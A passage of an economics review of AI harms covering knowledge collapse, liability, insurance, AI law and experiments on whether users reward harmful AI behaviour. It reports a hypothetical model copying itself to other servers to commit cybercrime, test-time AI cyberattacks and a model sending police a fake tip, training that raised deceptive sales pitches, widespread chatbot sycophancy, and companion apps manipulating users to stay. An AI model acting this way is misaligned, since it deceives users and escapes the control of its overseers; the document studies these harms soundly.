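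Kallel and El Louadi also say that the theory's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will get worse as the human knowledge behind it declines. Their version does predict this, but in the original equations the accuracy of AI advice does not depend on general knowledge. In the original, people make worse decisions because they no longer understand enough to use good advice. If AI advice stays accurate, that would count against Kallel and El Louadi's version but not against the original.

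The most serious objection is that AI may produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and to systems in mathematics and weather prediction. In the simplified example, AI that added 0.05 each period would exactly offset the fall in human effort from 0.8 to 0.3, and knowledge would stay at 0.8.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension of their model that adds synthetic data, which AI generates without human learning. A steady supply of this data prevents complete collapse, because some general knowledge remains even if people make no effort. More accurate advice still lowers the level at which knowledge settles, but this result assumes that the supply of synthetic data stays constant as advice improves. If the same progress that improves advice also lets AI discover more, knowledge could rise. This is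 most likely where a machine can check the answer, such as a mathematical proof, and least likely where checking is slow, such as testing whether a teaching method works.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model has no experts whose main work is producing and passing on general knowledge, and who would continue even if AI made learning less rewarding for everyone else. Adding such experts would remove the steady state with no knowledge, just as synthetic data does. But somebody would have to pay them, and AI could still lower knowledge towards the level that they can maintain alone.

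History gives some reason to doubt warnings about AI. Kallel and El Louadi recall that Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and that printing and the internet caused similar fears. They think these false alarms should make us less confident in the warnings about AI, but add that AI can replace reasoning itself, while earlier tools mostly stored or spread its results. The model fits this history fairly well, because printing and the internet help people pool general knowledge, which is always beneficial in the model.

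Kallel and El Louadi argue that no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse, and that a cap on accuracy would need an international agreement that would be hard to reach and verify. They say rules for particular professions might work, but they prefer better pooling, which a country or a profession can pursue alone.

### Temptation without any externality

AI can also leave a person worse off when no shared knowledge is involved. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model a junior researcher who chooses between a quick project that pays now and a long one that pays more later. She has a chance to become skilled only if she works without AI. Resisting an immediate reward lowers her utility by an amount that rises with the square of the reward she gives up.

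Suppose a researcher succeeds half the time unaided and 80% of the time with AI. A quick success is worth 1 and a long-project success is worth 3, after discounting for delay. If the weight on self-control is 1 and there is no AI, the long project is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5² = 1.25. Access to AI raises the tempting reward from 0.5 to 0.8, so the same project done unaided is worth 1.5 − 0.8² = 0.86. A patient researcher will still do it unaided because she wants the skill, but the AI's availability makes her worse off even though she never uses it.

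A less patient researcher may hand the long project to AI and stay unskilled, or give it up for a quick project with AI. But AI can also lead a researcher to acquire skills. Suppose the long project is worth 4 and the weight on self-control is 3.7. Without AI, staying unskilled is worth 1.08 per period and being skilled is worth only 1, because a skilled researcher could always finish a quick project and so faces more temptation. She therefore stays unskilled. With AI, temptation reduces the value of staying unskilled to 0.83, so she learns the skill if she is patient enough. She is then more capable but worse off than she was without AI, so AI's effect on skills is not a reliable measure of its effect on welfare.

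This harm is an internality, and markets can reduce it in a way that doesn't work for the loss of shared knowledge. A university might pay for an AI tutor that withholds answers until students have tried a problem, just as participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were willing to pay to block their own apps. Fudenberg and Levine recommend training rules and staged access to AI.

### What competition and liability could do

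The model of knowledge collapse doesn't include rival AI companies or courts, so any conclusions about them are inferences. Each user gains from more accurate advice, and no single user's effort noticeably changes general knowledge, so users will choose the most accurate adviser they can afford. A company that made its advice less precise would lose customers, while the knowledge it preserved would benefit everyone, including its rivals' customers. Competition to raise accuracy increases welfare until accuracy reaches the level where welfare peaks, but beyond that level it reduces welfare, and no company can profitably stop alone.

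Liability probably would not help either. A customer who received correct advice has no injury to sue over. Someone who needed an explanation that nobody wrote cannot show who would have written it, or which company's chatbot led that person not to write it. Without a plausible claimant, companies have no damages to pay and insurers have nothing to charge for, so the returned share through the courts is close to zero.

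Self-interest might still restrain AI companies, because they need fresh human knowledge to train their models. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) shows that a single provider can sometimes profit by refusing to answer questions on a new topic, which sends people to a human forum whose answers the provider can later use. In one ten-round example, staying silent for the first four rounds raises the provider's revenue by about 5% and users' welfare by about 8%. But the example has only one provider. Taitler and Ben-Porat point out that if there were several, users might go to a competitor instead of the forum, and then no provider would want to stay silent.

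*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) also finds that a competitive market uses too much AI when AI-made data is much less informative than human data, because users don't account for the damage to shared data. A tax on AI would help. A far-sighted monopolist protects the data because its future sales depend on it, but charges so much that a subsidy would be better than a tax. The calibration assumes that AI produces only 8% as much new information as people do, based on 2023 experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained image generators on their own output. The paper acknowledges that newer reasoning models may do better. The figure is probably out of date, and the case for a tax weakens as AI produces more new information.

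### Whether AI companies would pay for knowledge

Instead of holding back answers, AI companies could pay people to produce knowledge, and some already buy data from forums. This could support experts of the kind Robbins describes. But a company would pay according to what the knowledge is worth to it, which may be much less than what it is worth to everyone. In the *Market Design for AI* (2026) model, AI companies with buying power pay creators too little to motivate the best level of effort, and original work is penalized rather than earning a premium. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by modelling a platform that takes creators' responses into account when it sets prices.

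In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) argue that paying forums could also drive volunteers away, because people who answer questions for free may stop if they see a forum making money from their work. The paper proposes an exchange without money, in which an AI company sends a forum questions its model cannot answer well and the forum chooses which to publish. In simulations with real forum questions, the AI company got 51–63% of the benefit it would have had if both sides had shared all their information, and the forum got 58–70%. The questions that taught the model most were often not the ones that attracted readers, so the two sides' interests only partly overlap.

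A company that pays for answers also has a reason to keep them from its rivals. If it hires experts to write private training data, its model improves and its customers benefit. People who used to read such answers for free on a public forum benefit only if they become customers too.

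## How liability and insurance are meant to correct companies

Many harms from AI have a victim who can name the company responsible, though nobody can sue over a forum answer that was never written. If the victim can win damages, the company bears more of the harm it causes. Courts could in principle increase that share further by awarding more than the harm done. If only half of victims win their cases, doubling every award makes damages equal the total harm on average.

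### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. The table shows a made-up company deciding how much to test a chatbot that gives advice about medicines. In this example, the court considers thorough testing reasonable. The figures are in millions of dollars.

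| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Company pays under strict liability | Company pays under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Basic | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Thorough | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Exhaustive | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

Thorough testing is best for society because testing and the remaining harm together cost $6m, less than at any other level of testing. It is also the company's cheapest choice under both strict liability and negligence. But under negligence, patients bear the remaining $2m of harm, so the company may sell a product that costs society more than it is worth. If the chatbot is worth $5m before counting testing and harm, society loses $1m by having it. Under strict liability, the company would bear that loss and drop the product, but under negligence it would pay only the $4m for testing and launch the product for a $1m profit.

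Strict liability also requires courts to know less about precautions. If judges have heard only of basic testing and treat it as reasonable care, a company liable only for negligence will spend $2m on basic testing and stop there. A strictly liable company still has a reason to test thoroughly and to invent precautions that no judge has thought of. This matters for AI because nobody has settled what reasonable care is.

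A negligence rule works better than strict liability when many victims never sue. Suppose the company expects to pay for only half the harm it is liable for. Under strict liability, basic testing costs $4.5m in testing and liability combined, and thorough testing costs $5m, so the company chooses basic testing. Under negligence, basic testing still costs $4.5m, but thorough testing costs only $4m because it removes the liability, so the company tests thoroughly. However, victims must prove carelessness to win under negligence, which is hard when the evidence is on the company's servers, so fewer of them may win.

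### Liability or rules set in advance

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations that decide whether lawsuits or rules set in advance control a risk better:

1. Who knows more about the risk. If companies know more than regulators about a danger and the cost of preventing it, liability works better because it leaves the choice of precaution to them.
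2. Ability to pay. Damages beyond what a company owns cannot deter it, but a rule can still bind it.
3. The chance of escaping suit. Companies may never face a claim if harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace.
4. Administrative cost. Courts act only when someone brings a case, while a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike.

Knowledge and administrative cost usually favour liability, and the other two usually favour rules. Shavell concluded that society often needs both.

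Liability works best when a user is seriously harmed. The company has the chat logs and test results, the victim knows whose product it was, and a large provider can pay for individual injuries, though a small deployer might not be able to. Liability works less well for small harms spread across many users. If flattery from a chatbot leads ten million people to waste $20 each, the total loss is $200 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $20. Class actions, in which many people sue together, can solve this unless the users have signed away their right to join one.

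Customers may also protect themselves by refusing to buy dangerous products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews economic models in which this pressure wholly or partly replaces liability, and cites evidence that stronger liability sometimes does little for product safety. But in these models, the less customers can observe about a product's safety, the further companies' care falls below the best level. Liability therefore adds the most where users can't judge an AI product's safety for themselves.

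For environmental damage, the considerations mostly favour rules. If a data centre runs gas turbines, a health agency probably knows more than the owner about how the fumes affect people's lungs. The owner may be rich enough to pay damages, but a patient with asthma can hardly prove which chimney caused an attack. Measuring emissions also costs much less than holding thousands of trials about their effects. A limit on all turbines, whatever they power, is not specific to AI, so it can exist even where the AI market is unregulated.

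A company that contributes to the loss of shared knowledge is almost certain to escape suit, so its wealth and the cost of trials hardly affect whether liability would work. Regulators would struggle too, because neither they nor the companies have measured the elasticity of effort, on which the collapse of knowledge depends. A regulator could at least collect data from all the companies at once, but enforcing a cap on the accuracy of advice would be far harder than measuring fumes. Public money for forums and teaching may therefore be a better answer than either liability or a rule.

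### Harms too large to pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Even a large company can be judgment-proof if the harm is big enough. Suppose a $5bn precaution would remove a 1% chance of a disaster that does $1tn of harm. Society gains $10bn in expectation, twice what the precaution costs. But a company with $100bn to lose saves only 1% of that, or $1bn, so it doesn't buy the precaution. It bears only 10% of the expected harm, although the law makes it liable for all of it. It would need $500bn at stake to break even on the precaution. If it expects the government to rescue it, it has even less at stake.

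*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes a partial offset. If a disaster bankrupted a company, it would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so care is in effect cheaper. But if the risk of disaster is 1%, this lowers the effective cost of care by at most 1%.

Evidence from the oil and gas industry suggests that companies do more damage when they can escape liability through bankruptcy. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas insurance requirement that made this harder for producers. Small producers then did less environmental damage and produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. However, insurers are familiar with the dangers of oil wells, so they can price them much more easily than a disaster that has never happened.

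In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed that companies pay punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, when they cause a smaller harm of a kind that could have been a catastrophe. He also proposed to require AI companies to carry liability insurance.

Punitive damages for a smaller incident can charge a company for the part of a catastrophe it could never pay for. Suppose that without the $5bn precaution, the company also has a 20% chance of a related incident that does $1bn of harm, and that only one of the two events can happen. With ordinary damages, the precaution's expected saving rises from $1bn to $1.2bn, which is still less than its cost. The company could never pay for $900bn of the catastrophe's harm, or $9bn in expectation. A court would therefore add $45bn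 to the award for the smaller incident, since 20% of $45bn is $9bn. The precaution would then save the company an expected $10.2bn, so the company would take it.

The method depends on warnings, because if the related incident had less than a 4% chance of happening, even an award of everything the company owned would not make the precaution worth buying. Recent events suggest that warnings do occur. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes cyberattacks that AI models carried out during testing in summer 2026, including one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also cites a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

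A company might also buy a $100m patch that prevents the smaller incident, which would have served as a warning, but doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. Courts would therefore have to work out which small harms share a cause with the large ones, and how likely the large ones are. If a court estimated the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% when it was really 1%, the punitive damages would be about a tenth of what they should be, and the company would again decline to pay for reducing that risk.

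US law is another obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. At nine times the loss, the company in the example would have to spend $5bn on the precaution to save $3bn.

Compulsory insurance has a similar problem of scale. The company already stands to lose $100bn, so it would need at least $400bn of cover on top of that before the savings on its premium justified the precaution. The reinsurer Swiss Re put insured losses from all the world's natural catastrophes in 2024 at $137bn. Insurers could offer less cover, which would help with smaller disasters. Insurance may also combine poorly with punitive damages, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't let companies insure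 against them. Neither remedy can deter a company from risking human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the money.

### When insurers make companies more careful

Insurance can make harm more likely, because a company has less reason to avoid an accident if its insurer will pay for it. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers counter it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging careless companies more, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that ignore basic precautions. In the framework of *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

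If customers and courts already make a company act safely, insurance can only weaken its incentive to be careful. The paper therefore predicts that insurers will help little where a product causes small, frequent harms to its buyers, such as a chatbot that gives a customer bad advice. It predicts that they will help most where a rare disaster harms people who are not customers. One of its examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims cannot pressure the company by refusing to buy from it, the company may be unable to pay for the damage, and its founders may be too optimistic to take an unlikely danger seriously.

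Insurers can also pay for research that benefits a whole industry. American car insurers jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. Each insurer gains when there are fewer crashes, and a few large insurers can agree to share the cost much more easily than millions of drivers could. But some insurers have charged too little to win customers, rewarded companies for completing checklists rather than reducing risk, and encouraged them to hide information that might help a plaintiff. Insurance also covers only accidents, so it cannot discipline someone who uses AI to attack others on purpose.

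Insurers are unlikely to reduce the largest risks unless the law makes companies buy insurance. A company that would go bankrupt in a disaster does not pay for damage beyond its assets, so it has no reason to insure against that excess damage. The paper recommends that one specialist insurer, ideally owned jointly by the AI companies, provide the compulsory catastrophe insurance. A company could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, because that would bring in no outside money or scrutiny.

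A single insurer could collect information from every company and would gain from safety research that any of them could use. But if the companies own it, they might agree to be lenient with one another, and no competing insurer would expose them. The insurer would also have to set prices without past disasters to learn from. The paper rests mainly on theory and case studies and does not estimate how much harm an insurance requirement would prevent. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

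Many insurers have preferred not to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion leaves the risk with the policyholder, which may make a wealthy company more careful but does not change the incentives of one that could not pay a claim.

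Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from chatbot errors. These policies mostly cover routine failures that hurt a business or its customers. Under the theory, insurers have the smallest role in reducing harm from such failures. The policies may still help with Akerlof's problem of hidden quality, because a deployer can see whether an insurer will insure a model and at what price.

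### The law in the United States and Europe

The United States has no general federal AI liability law, so victims mostly rely on state laws on negligence and defective products. It is often unclear how these apply to software. In 2026, plaintiffs made progress with cases against Meta in New Mexico and Los Angeles. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, these cases treated social media as a product that can cause harm rather than as protected speech.

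The gap in liability is larger for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

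Two proposals in Congress would narrow this gap, one with a rule like negligence and the other with a rule like strict liability. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities, and would leave courts to decide what is reasonable. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable, but a company that couldn't pay the damages would have no more to lose than it does now.

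The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats standalone software as a product (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

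The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, and the public can't use it to claim for polluted air or lost knowledge. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. This defence may bring back some of the weakness of negligence law when AI fails in new ways.

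Courts can also extend older law. In 2026 a Munich court held Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI-written search summaries. Techdirt reports that the court did so because it considered the summaries Google's own content, not a list of search results. The ruling was a temporary injunction, so it stopped the false claims but did not settle how much Google might owe.

### Liability instead of regulation

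In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, with government support for binding safety standards. The Trump administration's allies answered that the companies should bear the consequences of their own choices. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that liability and market pressure already discipline them. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to. But Constantin reports that he also told them to stop seeking an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" or an approval process that would override product liability.

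Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument in Congress on 15 September, saying the best way to guarantee safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported Bessent's complaint that the companies were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a liability shield.

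Bessent was right that a liability shield would weaken the companies' incentives, since they would no longer owe damages that they can afford to pay. But liability works worst in the example he chose, because a company that destroyed the world would never pay damages. Even in a smaller disaster, its owners could lose no more than the company was worth. Bessent also said that the companies "can slow down any time they want to", but a company that slows down alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning, as in the race models.

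Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, objected to who would write the rules. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* quotes him as saying at a Reuters event, "We don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy." He was worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Senator Hawley raised the same objection at a 2023 hearing. He said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and suggested letting people sue instead.

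Some critics of the AI companies share this fear. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) attacks a draft bill, circulated by Anthropic in October, that would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout writes that the companies want immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own, and a federal law that overrides state laws.

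Regulators can also fail without being captured, because they know too little or move too slowly. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, criticises regulators on both grounds, but adds that plaintiffs have had little success suing technology companies. She would instead require AI engineers to hold licences, as doctors do. Courts may also lack expertise. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, doubts that judges and state governments can apply liability to AI consistently, and fears that differing state rules would hurt small developers. LawAI, a research institute, replies that he understates the limits of federal regulation and that liability suits many of the risks best.

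The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees with Sacks and Lonsdale that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but says this doesn't make regulation unnecessary. Aviation, for example, has both liability and regulation. When Hawley asked him in 2023 whether lawsuits would be enough, Marcus answered that litigation could take a decade or more and that existing law had too many gaps. The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, asks why, if enforcement after the event is so effective, so many bodies set standards in advance for things like building materials and electrical products.

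A slow lawsuit can still deter a company that expects to lose it, as Hawley pointed out. But the delay matters for a start-up that needs money now and may not exist in ten years. In AI, a decade would also cover many generations of models, so a judgment might come too late for developers to learn from it how much care to take with the current model.

Regulatory capture is mainly a reason to oppose rules that replace lawsuits. If a company could avoid liability by obtaining a regulator's approval, a captured regulator could shield it from lawsuits, and even an honest one would leave it no reason to do more than the rules required. A captured regulator does less damage if victims can still sue a company that followed the rules, though it could still keep out new competitors or set the kind of weak standard that backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model.

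Rules can also make lawsuits and insurance work better. Victims can't sue over an incident they never hear about, and insurers can't account for it in their premiums. A legal duty to report incidents would be an AI-specific rule, but it would help both find out about them. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and to repair any harm, according to Stanciuc. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

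## Experiments on whether users and buyers reward harmful AI behaviour

Customers can discipline a company by taking their business elsewhere, without needing a court or an insurer. That works only if they notice harmful behaviour and dislike it. If they prefer a chatbot that flatters them, or buy more from one that exaggerates, a company loses money by fixing the problem. Researchers have tested how customers respond by offering people, or AI models standing in for people, different versions of an AI system and recording which they favour.

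### Training AI to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 (about 8 billion parameters each), to compete for buyers, voters and readers. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source material. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two versions of a message, commented on them and chose one.

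The researchers compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the version that most characters chose, including the reasoning the model had written beforehand, and discarded the other version. In text feedback, they did the same and also trained the model to predict each character's comments. These comments contain more information than a win or a loss, for example that the price sounded good but the opening was dull.

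Rejection fine-tuning increased the Llama model's sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained version, where equally good pitches would win 50%. Text feedback increased sales by 5.9% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The paper's headline pairs the 6.3% increase in sales with the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although they come from different training methods.

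Misrepresentation was also rare. Under text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that a GPT-4o checker flagged rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The researchers ran the checker three times, and the whole increase comes from one run. In each of the other two, it flagged 26 pitches before training and 26 after.

Some of the other changes were much larger. Training Qwen with text feedback to write popular social media posts raised its disinformation rate from 1.66% to 4.79%, with similar results in all three runs. "Disinformation" here meant any number that did not appear in the source article. For example, one post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the article reported at least 78. But the same training cut Llama's rate from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became slightly more popular.

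El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns rose with both audiences, both models and both training methods, although half of the increases in misrepresentation were smaller than the variation between runs. With the new audience, however, invented numbers in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

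To check that the simulated buyers resembled real ones, El and Zou asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulation predicted. This is good evidence that the training made pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't mean that deception was the cause. The extra misrepresentation affected only about 0.3% of pitches, so even if each of those had turned a certain loss into a certain sale, they would account for only 0.3 percentage points of a gain of about 6. A company that trains its AI on sales alone may therefore get some deception it didn't ask for, but it could probably remove the deception and keep nearly all of the sales.

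The simulated buyers never received the product, so they could not return it or warn anyone else. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated AI sellers in markets with a reputation system, with and without warranties. Warranties brought deception close to zero when sellers faced higher fees or heavy debts, which supports Akerlof's point about guarantees. But in a price war, sellers deceived buyers about as much with warranties as without them.

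AI companies can also refuse to provide this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Flattery and trust

Chatbots that flatter users pose a different problem, because users may like the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

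Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

Endorsement made participants in the imagined disputes feel 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other. Their willingness to make amends, for instance by apologising, fell by 28% and 21%. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, a 25% increase in feeling in the right and a 10% drop in willingness to make amends, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

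Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic AI 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "honest". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

If a user loses a friend because a chatbot told him he had nothing to apologise for, his own loss is an internality and the friend's is an externality. The company loses nothing, and these ratings suggest it may gain a customer. Cheng and colleagues concluded that market forces alone were unlikely to solve the problem.

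Their comparison might make sycophancy look more popular than it otherwise would, because the alternative was an AI that disapproved of the user, and participants may simply have disliked being told off. The researchers considered a neutral version, but people often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order. A second AI step removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Since they could have chosen the neutral one instead, dislike of criticism cannot fully explain the appeal of sycophancy. People who chose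 the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Users who did not want more flattery

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to divide money between savings and a stock fund, or how much tax someone owed. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, or after talking for a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

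The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Participants also became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, which matters because people can converge on a wrong view. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

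In the more sycophantic version, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%. This chatbot did not push people apart either, but it no longer brought them measurably closer together, so the extra flattery removed most of the advice's effect.

Users didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. Asked whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, and knowing that their answer might be acted on, about 65% said yes. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference could range from a 3-point drop to almost zero. This rules out a strong demand for more flattery in these tasks. Participants cared more about which model they were using, and preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by 5.6 points.

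Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of the models gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but none was as sycophantic as the version with the special instructions, and sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024. The researchers consider this consistent with companies having already matched the level of flattery that users want. But sycophancy might also be a by-product of training that nobody has tuned, or companies might limit it for fear of bad publicity.

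### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in what people talked about, what the researchers compared and how they measured demand.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conflicts with other people | Personal situations | Money, estimates and simple games |
| More flattering version | Endorses what the user did | Affirms the user's views | Goes beyond any model on the market |
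| Less flattering version | Criticises what the user did | Neutral or challenging | Ordinary chatbot |
| Measure of demand | Stated intention to return | Which chatbot to continue with | Same or different chatbot for a later task |
| Result | 13% higher for the flattering version | 54.6% chose the flattering version | 1.5 points lower for the flattering version |

The choice of comparison probably matters most. The flattering chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do, so the experiment in effect compared today's products with a harsher alternative. Conlon and Schwardmann compared something close to today's products with a more flattering alternative. Their treatment was also much weaker, since it raised the share of supporting considerations from 62% to 77%, while Cheng and colleagues' went from criticism to endorsement.

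The findings are compatible if users like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. A company could then lose customers by making its chatbot much more critical, but would gain none by making it more flattering. Competition would therefore keep sycophancy near its present level. That level may be harmful, since in Cheng and colleagues' experiments a single conversation at about that level made people less willing to apologise.

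The subject of the conversation could also explain the difference. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants earned more if they made a good decision, so they had a reason to want information. Someone who has just fallen out with her sister may want comfort, and the other two experiments did not reward participants for taking good advice. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when a question touches on a person's identity. They also found that people were less keen to consult AI about decisions with a moral side.

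The outcomes also differ. Feeling in the right is an attitude and willingness to apologise is an intention, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann mostly measured decisions that could affect participants' pay. People may report a change of attitude more readily than they change what they do with their money. An experiment that varied both the subject and the level of flattery would show how much each contributes, but nobody has run one yet.

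### Keeping users from leaving

Companies that make companion apps, which offer an AI friend or romantic partner, have a more direct reason to exploit their users. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay on the app longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

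Researchers had GPT-4o play the user in short conversations with six popular apps. Each conversation ended with a farewell, and the researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user talking, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and sold no premium extras at the time. The contrast fits the idea that profit drives the behaviour, but one app is too few to separate the effect of profit from the effect of designing for wellness.

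In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral message or one taken from the apps, and participants could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and how much the company deserved to be sued.

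| Reply to the user's goodbye | Seconds the user stayed | Intention to quit | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 46 | 17 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 43 | 17 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 48 | 16 |
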